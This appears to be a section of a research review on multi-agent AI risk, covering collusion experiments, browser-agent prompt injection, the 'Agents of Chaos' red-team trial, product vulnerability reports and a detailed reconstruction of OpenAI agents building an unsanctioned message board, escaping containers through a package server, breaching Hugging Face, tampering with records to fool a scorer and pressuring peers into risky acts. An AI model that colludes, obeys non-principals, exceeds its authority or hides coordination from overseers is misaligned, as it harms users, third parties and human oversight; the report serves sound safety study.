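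Agents agreed on prices much faster in a pricing game run by Anthropic. Three to eight agents had the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. The difference from the fantasy game is understandable, since a price floor is one number that every seller can check, while a large program has thousands of interdependent parts.

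Anthropic adds that the agents still colluded when it removed every direct channel, by matching prices to the penny through a public list. This evidence is hard to interpret without knowing the price they matched, because sellers with identical costs who compete fiercely should also end up at the same price, just above cost. Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice. In an early version of the game-building test, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their code branch the same name.

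Another experiment produced coordination that fits none of the definitions neatly. Anthropic gave three agents the same program to rewrite, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. The agents began by sabotaging one another's work and, in many runs, locking one another out. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs. In several of those runs they held a speed contest between the languages, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. Nobody had authorised the contest, and it left two of the three users worse off. But the losing agents gained nothing either, so it wouldn't count as collusion under Foxabbott and colleagues' definition.

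### Are the agents only following the set-up?

A sceptic could say that the design of these experiments produces their results, because an agent told to maximise profit will look for ways to raise prices, and an agent given a private channel will assume that it should use it. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the channel, which they expected capable models to interpret as an implicit nudge to collude. Some of the studies are less open to this objection than others.

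| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What stayed fixed | Result with the least prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Colosseum* tasks | Private channel; instruction to favour the pair | A joint score for the team | More suspicious messages, no detectable change in actions on average |
| Offers of secret tools | Wording of the offer; instruction to maximise | The game's scoring rules | Most models still accepted |
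| Double auction | Messaging; pressure; oversight | Instruction to maximise profit | Trades below the competitive price |
| Pricing game | Private channel | Each agent's profit motive | Matching prices at an unstated level |

Zeng and Rudzicz tested the effect of the instruction to maximise by removing it. All eight models with public weights behaved as before. GPT-4.1 still always accepted the channel, but its acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 68% for the channel and 24% for the hint, while Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted both every time. The instruction therefore explains much of the behaviour of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, but little of the other models' behaviour. The agents still had an incentive, though, because the rules awarded points for winning.

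*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), by researchers from ten institutions including Microsoft Research, makes the broader claim that agents reproduce familiar failures of human societies without being told to. It covers agents that compete for computing resources or market share, pass work down a chain, or reach group decisions. Agents that compete for market share have a reason to collude even if nobody mentions collusion, so the lack of an instruction only partly answers the sceptic's objection.

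The no-hint runs in *Colosseum* come closest to meeting it, because those agents had a shared goal, a neutrally described channel and no reward for favouring a partner. The agents still talked slightly differently, and one model may also have acted differently. On this evidence the sceptic is largely right about spontaneous collusion. Experiments that tell two agents to form a secret coalition test their capabilities and provide very little evidence of what they would do unasked.

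The objection is weaker where agents have something to gain. Companies do tell agents to maximise profit, and colleagues do have private channels, so an experiment with both resembles a situation that could easily arise. An owner who asks a pricing agent for higher profits has not authorised it to fix prices with her competitors. If it does so to follow her instruction, it exceeds its authority, and her customers pay the same inflated price whether or not the agent had any inclination of its own to collude.

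All these researchers also knew which agents to watch. Nakamura and colleagues chose the pair that got the private channel, and calculating their coalition advantage requires knowing which agents are in the coalition. Identifying them would be much harder in a group of hundreds, where any two or more agents could be colluding.

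## Live trials and vulnerability reports

In the experiments described so far, researchers designed the auctions, hospitals and card games and chose what the agents could reach. Some commercial agents work inside people's own browsers and accounts, where no one has limited their access as carefully. Evidence from these products is less tidy but closer to the situation of the surveying firm, whose agents share a browser.

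### Logged in on every site

Under a browser's same-origin policy, code in a page from one site can't read or change a page from another. The owner of the surveying firm can therefore have her bank open in one tab and a dubious shop in the next without the shop seeing her balance. The policy doesn't restrict the owner, who can read both tabs and copy anything between them.

An agent that operates a user's browser might read a shop's page and then open her bank's, and the browser will attach her session cookie as if she had clicked. If a stranger has put a prompt injection on the shop's page, that text can direct what the agent does on the bank's site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, conclude that the policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

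Seven browsers with AI agents were tested in late January and early February 2026. One test checked whether the agent would read an embedded frame, which is a part of a page that can come from a different site, as many advertisements do. Another checked whether it would read a tab open on a different site.

| Browser agent | Reads a frame from another site | Reads a tab open on another site |
|---|---|---|
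| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No |

All the agents could also see pages as they appeared to a logged-in user. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated an attack in Atlas's Agent Mode in which one site stole data from another, and they found the conditions for the same attack in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet. They didn't try sophisticated prompt injections, because other researchers had already shown that some succeed. Their table records only what the agents did, so a "no" might mean only that the model declined that time. Firefox's agent, however, couldn't reveal the contents of a frame whatever the prompt said,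 because it never receives them.

The companies had more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies, while Anthropic, Perplexity and Mozilla had not answered when the paper appeared. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked an end-to-end prompt injection attack. Some companies already try to restrict which sites their agents can reach. Google's design aims to limit the agent to sites related to its task, and Anthropic blocks its agent from sensitive sites such as banks.

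An agent can open other sites itself, even if it can't read the user's open tabs. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a flaw of this sort in Comet. When a user asked for a summary of a page, the agent could follow instructions that a stranger had left there and use her full privileges on any site where she was logged in. They reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity produced an incomplete fix within two days. The flaw appeared to be closed by 13 August, so they published on 20 August, but further tests then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully fixed it.

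Both of them work for Brave, which makes a rival browser. Brave later disclosed another flaw in Comet, and one in a browser called Fellou, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025). Brave has a commercial reason to publicise its competitors' flaws, but the academics Roesner and Kohlbrenner found the conditions for a similar attack in Comet months later.

These tests involved one agent at a time, but a second agent in the same profile should be able to use every session that the first can. At the surveying firm, only the bookkeeping agent needs the bank session, but the purchasing agent, which works mainly on suppliers' websites, could use it too. A prompt injection on a supplier's page could therefore lead to a bank transfer without involving the bookkeeping agent.

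### Six agents and twenty testers

Browser tests last minutes, but for *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks and invited 20 AI researchers to try to break them. The agents used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat, e-mail, memory files and a command line. Four of the agents, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and shared a server on the chat service Discord. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a second Discord server.

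Each agent had its own virtual machine, storage and e-mail account. It could run any command on that machine and rewrite the files that held its memories and instructions. The agents shared chat channels and could e-mail one another, but they didn't share a disk.

Every agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change or revoke its permissions. Non-owners could also send the agent messages. The agent's instructions named its owner but gave it no reliable way to check who was writing. The delegation standards try to solve this problem with tokens and signatures.

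The agents were less independent than this description suggests. People prompted most of their actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own. They also had far more freedom on their machines than a cautious company would allow. Shapira and colleagues count at least ten significant security breaches. They wanted to show that certain failures can happen, for which one example is enough, and didn't try to estimate how common those failures are.

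### Taking orders from non-owners

Doug and Mira ran commands, listed files and transferred data for a researcher who was not their owner, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. Ash gave another non-owner a list of 124 e-mails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Jarvis managed a fictional owner's mailbox, where the team had planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number but disclosed it, along with everything else, when a non-owner asked for whole e-mails.

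Jarvis was a confused deputy under Siu and colleagues' formal definition, since the non-owner had no right to the mailbox. The non-owner asked directly and did not need to hide an instruction in a document. The agents seem to have judged requests mostly by whether they looked dangerous, which is a poor guide to whether the person has any right to make them. For example, a request for a list of recent e-mails looks the same whether it comes from an owner or a stranger.

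Ash also put a non-owner's wishes ahead of its owner's property. The non-owner e-mailed it a made-up password as a secret and later pressed it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting e-mail, so it proposed resetting its entire e-mail set-up, asked the non-owner to confirm, and went ahead. Its owner had to reinstall the software. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website. In a shared workspace, another agent could have relied on that report.

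Impersonating the owner was harder, and several researchers failed before one succeeded. Ash noticed when a non-owner whose requests it had already refused took on the owner's display name, because the person's permanent Discord user ID had not changed. But in a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange, it accepted the same person as its owner, deleted its memory and instruction files, and handed over administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions, although that would help only on Discord.

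Even a person who claimed no authority could get an agent to meet his demands. Ash had published a post that named six researchers without their consent, and one of them complained. He rejected each remedy as inadequate until Ash had removed the researchers' names from its memory files and promised to leave the server. Ash kept that promise for over an hour, until its owner noticed that someone else was directing it and told it that the server was its own. Ash then agreed to stay.

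### What the agents passed on

The most serious case involving several agents began when a non-owner persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server, which the non-owner could still edit afterward. Ash kept a link to the document in its memory and later obeyed rules that the non-owner had added. It removed people from the server, including researchers, and tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also sent Jarvis the link and explained the document's purpose, although nobody had told it to.

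Ash's memory recorded where the rules were but not who could change them, so a stranger's later instructions came through the link as readily as the text Ash had helped to write. Shapira and colleagues say that sharing the link extended the attacker's control to a second agent, Jarvis. That claim goes somewhat further than their account, which doesn't describe anything Jarvis did as a result. The account also doesn't report that Flux, which received one of Ash's manipulative emails, actually shut down.

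In another test, a non-owner asked Ash and Flux to keep replying to each other. They did so for at least nine days, designed a protocol for coordinating their work, and used about 60,000 tokens. That is a small number, since Anthropic's swarm of bug-hunting agents used 450 times as many. Flux also set up a background job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely. Neither agent's owner had asked for a protocol, so this was unsanctioned coordination, but it wasn't collusion because the agents gained nothing from it.

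The same two agents also showed that an agent in a shared channel can lose track of who is speaking. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly so that the two could compare. Ash correctly identified the mistake but didn't intervene, and Flux took about six minutes to sort it out.

Some exchanges between the agents were useful. Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, and the two worked out why Doug's method failed on Mira's machine. In another case, a researcher separately asked each agent to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When their owner reminded them to check their e-mail, both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the request looked like social engineering (manipulating someone into giving up access). Mira agreed to stop complying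 with such requests. Nobody had asked Doug to warn Mira, so this too was unsanctioned coordination, but it made both agents safer.

But a false warning can spread in the same way. After the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as Ash's owner told it that a certain man was planning violence and asked it to alert everyone. Ash e-mailed the invented accusation to its contacts, and within minutes people from the trial were asking about it.

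### Requests that the agents refused

The agents also resisted some attempts to manipulate them. One refused to post a malicious announcement aimed at other agents, whether the instruction came as disguised text or inside a picture, and it rejected more than 14 attempts to pass off typed text as a system command. An agent also refused to forge an e-mail's sender, even when told that this was a harmless exercise. Jarvis had already disclosed its owner's bank details, but it refused to change the account number in the stored e-mail, even though it could access the storage that held the mail server's files.

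Doug and Mira received an e-mail from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. Both correctly rejected the claim. But they confirmed their decision by asking the Discord account whether it was genuine, and an impostor would also have said yes. Each then treated the other's agreement as further evidence, though both relied on that account. If the e-mail had been true, their real owner would have had no way to convince them.

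These results can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because Shapira and colleagues did not record every unsuccessful attempt. They also warn that a failed attack might succeed if someone tried it differently. Nor should the trial be used to compare models. The worst breaches involved agents running Kimi K2.5, but the researchers did not systematically try the same things on the agents running Claude Opus 4.6.

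### Flaws reported in products

A vulnerability report is usually better evidence than a story about an agent that misbehaved, because a researcher has made a particular product fail and told the vendor how. It shows that the flaw existed in that version with those settings, but not how often anyone exploited it. Many reports come from companies that sell protection against the flaw they describe, and vendors have reason to call a flaw intended behaviour. The reports below are examples, not a complete list.

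Many programmers use more than one coding agent on the same project, perhaps so that one can review the other's work. The agents' settings are files in the shared repository. In September 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that a prompt injection could make GitHub Copilot change the settings of Anthropic's Claude Code, giving it permissions the programmer had not granted. Willison (2025), in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, points out that well-designed agents had by then stopped editing their own settings, but that a second agent could get around this protection. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, decided that the problem was not severe enough to need an immediate fix, though it might look at improvements.

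This is a practical example of two agents that are less safe together than apart. An agent that protects its own settings but leaves other agents' settings exposed will pass a test in which it runs alone. Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, found the same weakness before learning of Rehberger's post, and reported in March 2026 that it could still be exploited even as agents got better at protecting themselves. Because two people found it separately, the result is unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of Rehberger's set-up.

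Agents can also recruit each other. The security company AppOmni studied Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of agents for handling companies' support tickets and other records. By default, agents deployed to the same chat channel joined one team and could find one another, often without the user realising. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of research, used an account with few privileges to write a ticket containing a prompt injection. When an administrator had a harmless agent process the ticket, that agent enlisted a more powerful one, and Costello's account received the contents of a ticket it had no right to read. This happened even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on.

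The agents had used the administrator's authority rather than the ticket writer's. Naik and colleagues' personnel database leaked in much the same way. Costello notes that such attacks succeed only when agents' tools run without a person's approval. ServiceNow told him the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) covered the finding in November, the same month AppOmni (2025) launched a product to detect such attacks on ServiceNow's agents.

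A more conventional flaw in ServiceNow's platform became public in January 2026. It let someone who had not logged in impersonate another user, and AppOmni, which discovered it, found that an attacker could then direct agents with that user's privileges. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an entry in a Spanish public vulnerability database, rates the flaw critical and records that ServiceNow had updated the systems it hosts in October 2025. According to TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*, nobody had seen an attacker use it. The error was in how the platform identified people, so an attack did not require a language model to misread anything, but an impostor can do more harm through an agent with broad permissions.

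Agents that belong to different organisations may share only a conversation. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a financial assistant and a research assistant that communicated through the Agent2Agent protocol. A user asked the financial assistant for news, and it delegated the request to the research assistant, which the team had made malicious. Before returning the news, the research assistant sent the financial assistant further requests, in an exchange that an ordinary chat window would not have shown the user. In one test the financial assistant revealed its instructions and its earlier conversation with the user, and in another it bought ten shares that she had not ordered.

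The two assistants shared a session's memory, and the purchase was made on the user's authority. Unit 42 found no flaw in the protocol itself, so no vendor had one to fix. When it published its tests in October 2025, it had not seen anyone use the technique outside them. It regards the risk as lower when one administrator controls all the agents. The report promotes several Palo Alto Networks products, but none is required for the measure Unit 42 considers most effective, which is asking the user to confirm important actions through a channel the model can't influence.

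Like Hardy's search for a faulty line in the compiler, these replies concern individual parts rather than how they work together. ServiceNow's agents found other agents because their settings allowed it, and Agent2Agent carried messages as its designers intended. Each vendor can fairly say that its own component worked. Such flaws are slow to fix because nobody is clearly responsible for the combination.

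### Twenty thousand Instagram accounts

Most of these reports involve no known victims. One exception began in March 2026, when Meta gave its AI support assistant the power to reset passwords for Facebook and Instagram users. 404 Media first reported that hackers had taken over prominent Instagram accounts by asking the assistant for access. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the accounts of the Obama White House and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force briefly displayed pro-Iranian images.

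Meta dated the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The day after the discovery, a Meta spokesman said the company had fixed the problem, but more users reported losing their accounts the next day, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Meta then disabled the assistant and, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, began checking its other chatbots.

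The case involved only one agent, so it is not evidence about agents that share a workspace, but the support system was a confused deputy on a large scale.

Journalists generally say that the hackers tricked the chatbot. Meta, quoted in SecurityWeek, says that the tool "worked properly" and blames a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the e-mail address a person gave matched the one on the account. Both descriptions can be true, but Meta's is more useful for preventing a repeat, because ordinary software can compare two addresses correctly every time, while a language model asked to judge who should get a new password will sometimes be wrong.

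Meta's notice gives the number of people affected as 20,225. Meta counted users whose passwords had been reset through the tool, who had no second login check such as a code sent to their phone, and whose accounts hackers had probably taken over. Meta cautions that the true figure may be lower because some of the people who reset a password and logged in may have been the accounts' real owners.

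## The OpenAI package-server case

Unlike Meta's support assistant, which worked alone, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages in July 2026 through a server they all used, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two reports published on 26 August 2026 reconstruct the case. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives an outside view. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

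The server ran Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. OpenAI trains and tests its agents in containers, which are isolated computing environments, and many of these had no direct internet access. Agents that needed software got it from the package server, and OpenAI had given them a shared login for this purpose. OpenAI was the principal of every agent, but it had given each one a separate task and had not asked them to work together.

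### A note asking for a file

On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to get out through the package server and failed, but left a file there. On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another container might have the file, and left a note on the server asking for it.

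The next day, other agents exploring the server began to find such notes and write their own. The notes gradually became a message board. OpenAI had issued the shared login so that agents could install packages. According to the company, the agents didn't exploit any vulnerability to build the board, because the login also let them write to the server.

By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the package server, partly using information from the board. This made the server a confused deputy, since it could connect to outside sites and the agents could not. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The technical report doesn't mention any action that followed.

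### The alert and the rebuild

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the package server. In ExploitGym, each agent must break into an assigned program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof.

A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The agents continued until late on 4 July, when the volume of their requests made the server unavailable.

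That outage led to a second investigation, which found that agents had taken over the server. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI took the server offline and replaced it. OpenAI also removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, and restricted the requests they could make. The new server started empty, so the old messages were gone. Tests resumed on 7 July.

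OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at this point that the board existed or how significant it was. Staff had identified the board more than a week earlier, but the information seems not to have reached those leaders. The rebuild addressed the security breach but not the coordination behind it.

### A new board in nineteen hours

The earliest new run that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 on 7 July. OpenAI dates the first new message between agents to 16:01 the next day, about 19 hours later.

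Removing the shared login did not stop agents from communicating. On the new server, they could leave one another short messages with only the permissions needed to install packages. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, Artifactory was not designed to stop its users from communicating. Agents could have left messages in a shared folder too.

Erasing the old messages didn't help much either. OpenAI says the agents that built the new board ran on an internal research model that had trained while the old board was in use. Each new agent started without the old messages, but training may already have made the model more likely to look for other agents and write to them.

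The most widely used board began that evening, when an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of nearly 60 each. These agents were a small minority of the at least tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

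Within hours, the agents on the board worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into the assigned program. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected a second check, in which a model would read the record of each agent's actions and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent could have earned a perfect score just by submitting the flag. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past the nonexistent check, much as agents in the AI Village had searched for an invented list of contacts.

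### The attack on Hugging Face

This search led to the attack. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain useful records of similar tests, and asked on the board whether anyone had a login. The next morning another agent found working credentials that people had left exposed online, and shared them. On 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

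Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined in. The overall proportion, 700 out of 1,200, is much lower because it includes every agent that used the board over five days, even those that arrived later or had already stopped. Some of the 533 may have helped only briefly.

About 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. Wijk and colleagues had a model read the agents' records and list every reason each one gave.

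| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Reset the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

OpenAI's account of the attack emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The model that read the records labelled interest in the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and interest in solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully, and say the two motives were often hard to separate. But the agents already had a way to produce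 the flags, which makes the scorer explanation more plausible.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time, including all 11 that a model had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the agents' runs, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July.

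When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did not yet know that its own agents were responsible for the breach. It was asking, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about agents inside OpenAI's own infrastructure led to another investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI connected the two incidents. Some of those agents ran on a different internal model, which had taken no part in the original attack. They had regained control of the package server, a shared workspace, by using material that earlier agents had left there.

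### Assignments without authority

About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 started the board, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task and a much larger remaining budget, so it could work longer. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects and let it take over the research.

The successor then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. While active, it issued about 10% of all assignments on the board, though its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July as other coordinators became busier. Many recipients passed parts of their work to other agents. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the successor. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50% of the agents, but even 15% would be a large share to reach for one agent that nobody had put in charge.

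Tracing authority along such a chain is simple. OpenAI had authorised PHASEONE10841 to attack one program through one vulnerability:

C₀ = {attack the assigned program through the specified vulnerability}

The successor's own task gave it the same authority, so it could have passed on at most permission to attack that one program, and OpenAI had not allowed it to delegate even that. Breaking into Hugging Face was not in C₀, so by Gallo's intersection rule no agent further down the chain could have the authority to do it, however many agents had approved it.

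But a service that applied this rule would have stopped only some of the work. Much of what the coordinators assigned was research that an agent could do inside its own container, without asking another service for permission. Hugging Face received its users' valid credentials, so checking the credentials alone could not show that an agent in a test had sent the request, let alone which other agent had assigned it.

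Some assignments also made agents confused deputies. A coordinator could not touch another agent's assigned program, but it could persuade that agent to shut the program down as an experiment. Unlike Hardy's compiler, these agents could often see that the request did not come from their principal, but they still treated it as a reason to act.

An OpenAI researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that training agents to collaborate might explain why the agents took such requests as instructions. That may be part of the answer, but the attack could spread without direct orders. Only 25 of the 100 agents in the table mentioned an assignment or division of labour. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

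### Holds, vetoes and signatures

Hundreds of agents working on the same systems got in one another's way, so they made rules. An agent could claim ownership of a shared resource, post HOLD to ask others to leave it alone, or post VETO to block a proposal.

Agents sometimes handled shared work well. In one team, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it, since only the owner was supposed to write there. It looked up what the team had done in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked the agent and took over again. But another agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier proposal, and went ahead when nobody did. Others ignored holds or overwrote one another's work.

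The rules could also restrain an agent. One agent found access to an email account on a machine the agents had broken into, and considered emailing a researcher to ask for a private dataset. It asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped it.

Consulting the board could also make a forbidden action seem permitted. An agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud computing service noted that there were no holds on them and that the board did not prohibit their use outside Hugging Face. It concluded that it was free to see what they could access, but the board never had the authority to permit that. An agent that has stopped asking what its principal wants can mistake a rule against interfering with other agents for authorisation.

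On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action on that agent's behalf. Some agents then began signing important messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and by the end of the day they had sent 429 signed messages. A signature, like the tokens in the delegation standards, showed which agent had sent a message but not whether the sender had any authority. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

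### Pressure to take risks for the group

Some experiments were likely to end the run of the agent that carried them out, but the group could still learn from them because other agents would be left to read the results. The successor assigned several agents to recruit volunteers, particularly volunteers with little budget left.

The recruiters often argued that a volunteer had nothing to lose. Many agents had already seen a flag obtained by the shortcut and expected the imaginary second check to disqualify them. One agent promised to take part in an experiment, reasoning, "We should obey collective", but later tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter reminded it of its commitment and said the result could save hundreds of others. The agent then seems to have decided to go ahead, though Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it did. Another agreed to give up a very large remaining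 budget after others urged it to sacrifice itself.

Such cases don't fit Foxabbott and colleagues' definition of collusion, which requires every colluder to gain. An agent that ruined its own run for the group expected to gain nothing at best. The group didn't clearly gain either, since by 13 July it had found no general way past the check it expected. The agents did coordinate without permission, and they harmed both OpenAI and Hugging Face. Whether the whole case was collusion depends on whether a hoped-for benefit counts as a gain.

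Some agents declined. One recognised that others were uploading malicious datasets and decided not to take part. Another obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but chose not to do either on ethical grounds, though it continued with the rest of the attack. The agent that had first proposed one kind of risky experiment prepared to run it, then called it off minutes before submitting its own task because it had calculated that the likely benefit was too small to justify the risk to its score.

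Refusals like these were rare, and none of the agents in the records alerted a person. A search of about 1,300 records found only three to six agents that considered doing so. One decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, and another noted that there was no user to tell. Agents that saw no way to report the problem did not look for one. Some raised their concerns on the board instead, where only other agents read them.

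### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to training that taught models to work together, tasks the agents could not complete, and persistence. Rewards for cheating during training were a further cause and made the other three more dangerous.

OpenAI trains its models to divide work among sub-agents through a collaboration tool. It believes some of them generalised from this and began contacting other agents even when the tool was unavailable. Its researchers looked for evidence in the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents should not have had, rose sharply.

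This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation but does not prove it. Communication may have become more serious because the agents grew more capable, or because it helped them earn rewards for reasons unrelated to the tool. A better test would compare two models trained identically except for the tool, but OpenAI reports no such comparison.

The evidence about impossible tasks is more convincing. Across many attempts, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one:

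(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, but ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be completed through the specified vulnerability. This estimate is higher than OpenAI's, but the two can be consistent because a model may get a correct flag another way. The difference in discussion is so large that task difficulty almost certainly mattered, though most agents given difficult tasks may still never have found the board.

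On persistence, OpenAI points out that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join. Working longer may make a model more likely to use forbidden methods, or an agent that runs for days may simply have more chances to find a message board. The data do not show which explanation is right, but either would give a company reason to limit how long an agent keeps trying.

OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the interface had no option for this. The agent took control of the machine to change the time and received a reward. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the internal model. An agent with that history would have learned to look for another way to complete a task when it was blocked.

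About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public, but without the safeguards in customers' versions. The behaviour was therefore not confined to one experimental model.

OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. That may be right about the attack's scale, but it is harder to accept for the coordination, which began in May with a spreadsheet and a protein file and started again within a day of the tests resuming. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to create improvised boards since at least May.

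### How far the investigation could check

Wijk and colleagues investigated the period from 26 June to 13 July, which OpenAI chose, and nearly all the records they read were from 7 July or later. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's response was adequate, or what the agents did inside OpenAI's systems after 13 July. They had no access to the internal model, which OpenAI had shut down, and did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI is therefore the only source for its account of the causes and for most of its account of May and June.

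OpenAI's involvement gives good reason to question the investigation's independence. The company supplied the records, could remove any information that was not already public, and commented on drafts, including their tone and emphasis. It also added one of the seven questions, which asked whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

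The investigators acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. But they say they stand by their substantive findings, and that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report marks. Readers can't check whether anything else was removed, but the report does include findings that are awkward for OpenAI, such as the agents' tampering with records, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

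The team planned two days on site but spent six, over three visits. By the second visit they had roughly 285 records, which OpenAI estimated covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit they received more, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check that these were nearly complete, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one, finding it for 99 of them. They estimate that the records captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

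Some records were partly false because agents had altered them while trying to deceive the scorer. The team found clear evidence of this in at least 96 records, or about 7%. All the alterations it found were small and obvious tests. Larger ones would have been harder to detect, but the team argues that if agents had made any, it would have expected to find some of intermediate size too. This argument is reasonable, but it can't rule out a few successful alterations.

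AI also did most of the analysis. Many records contained millions of words or word fragments, far too much for three people to read in six days, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search and summarise them. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about.

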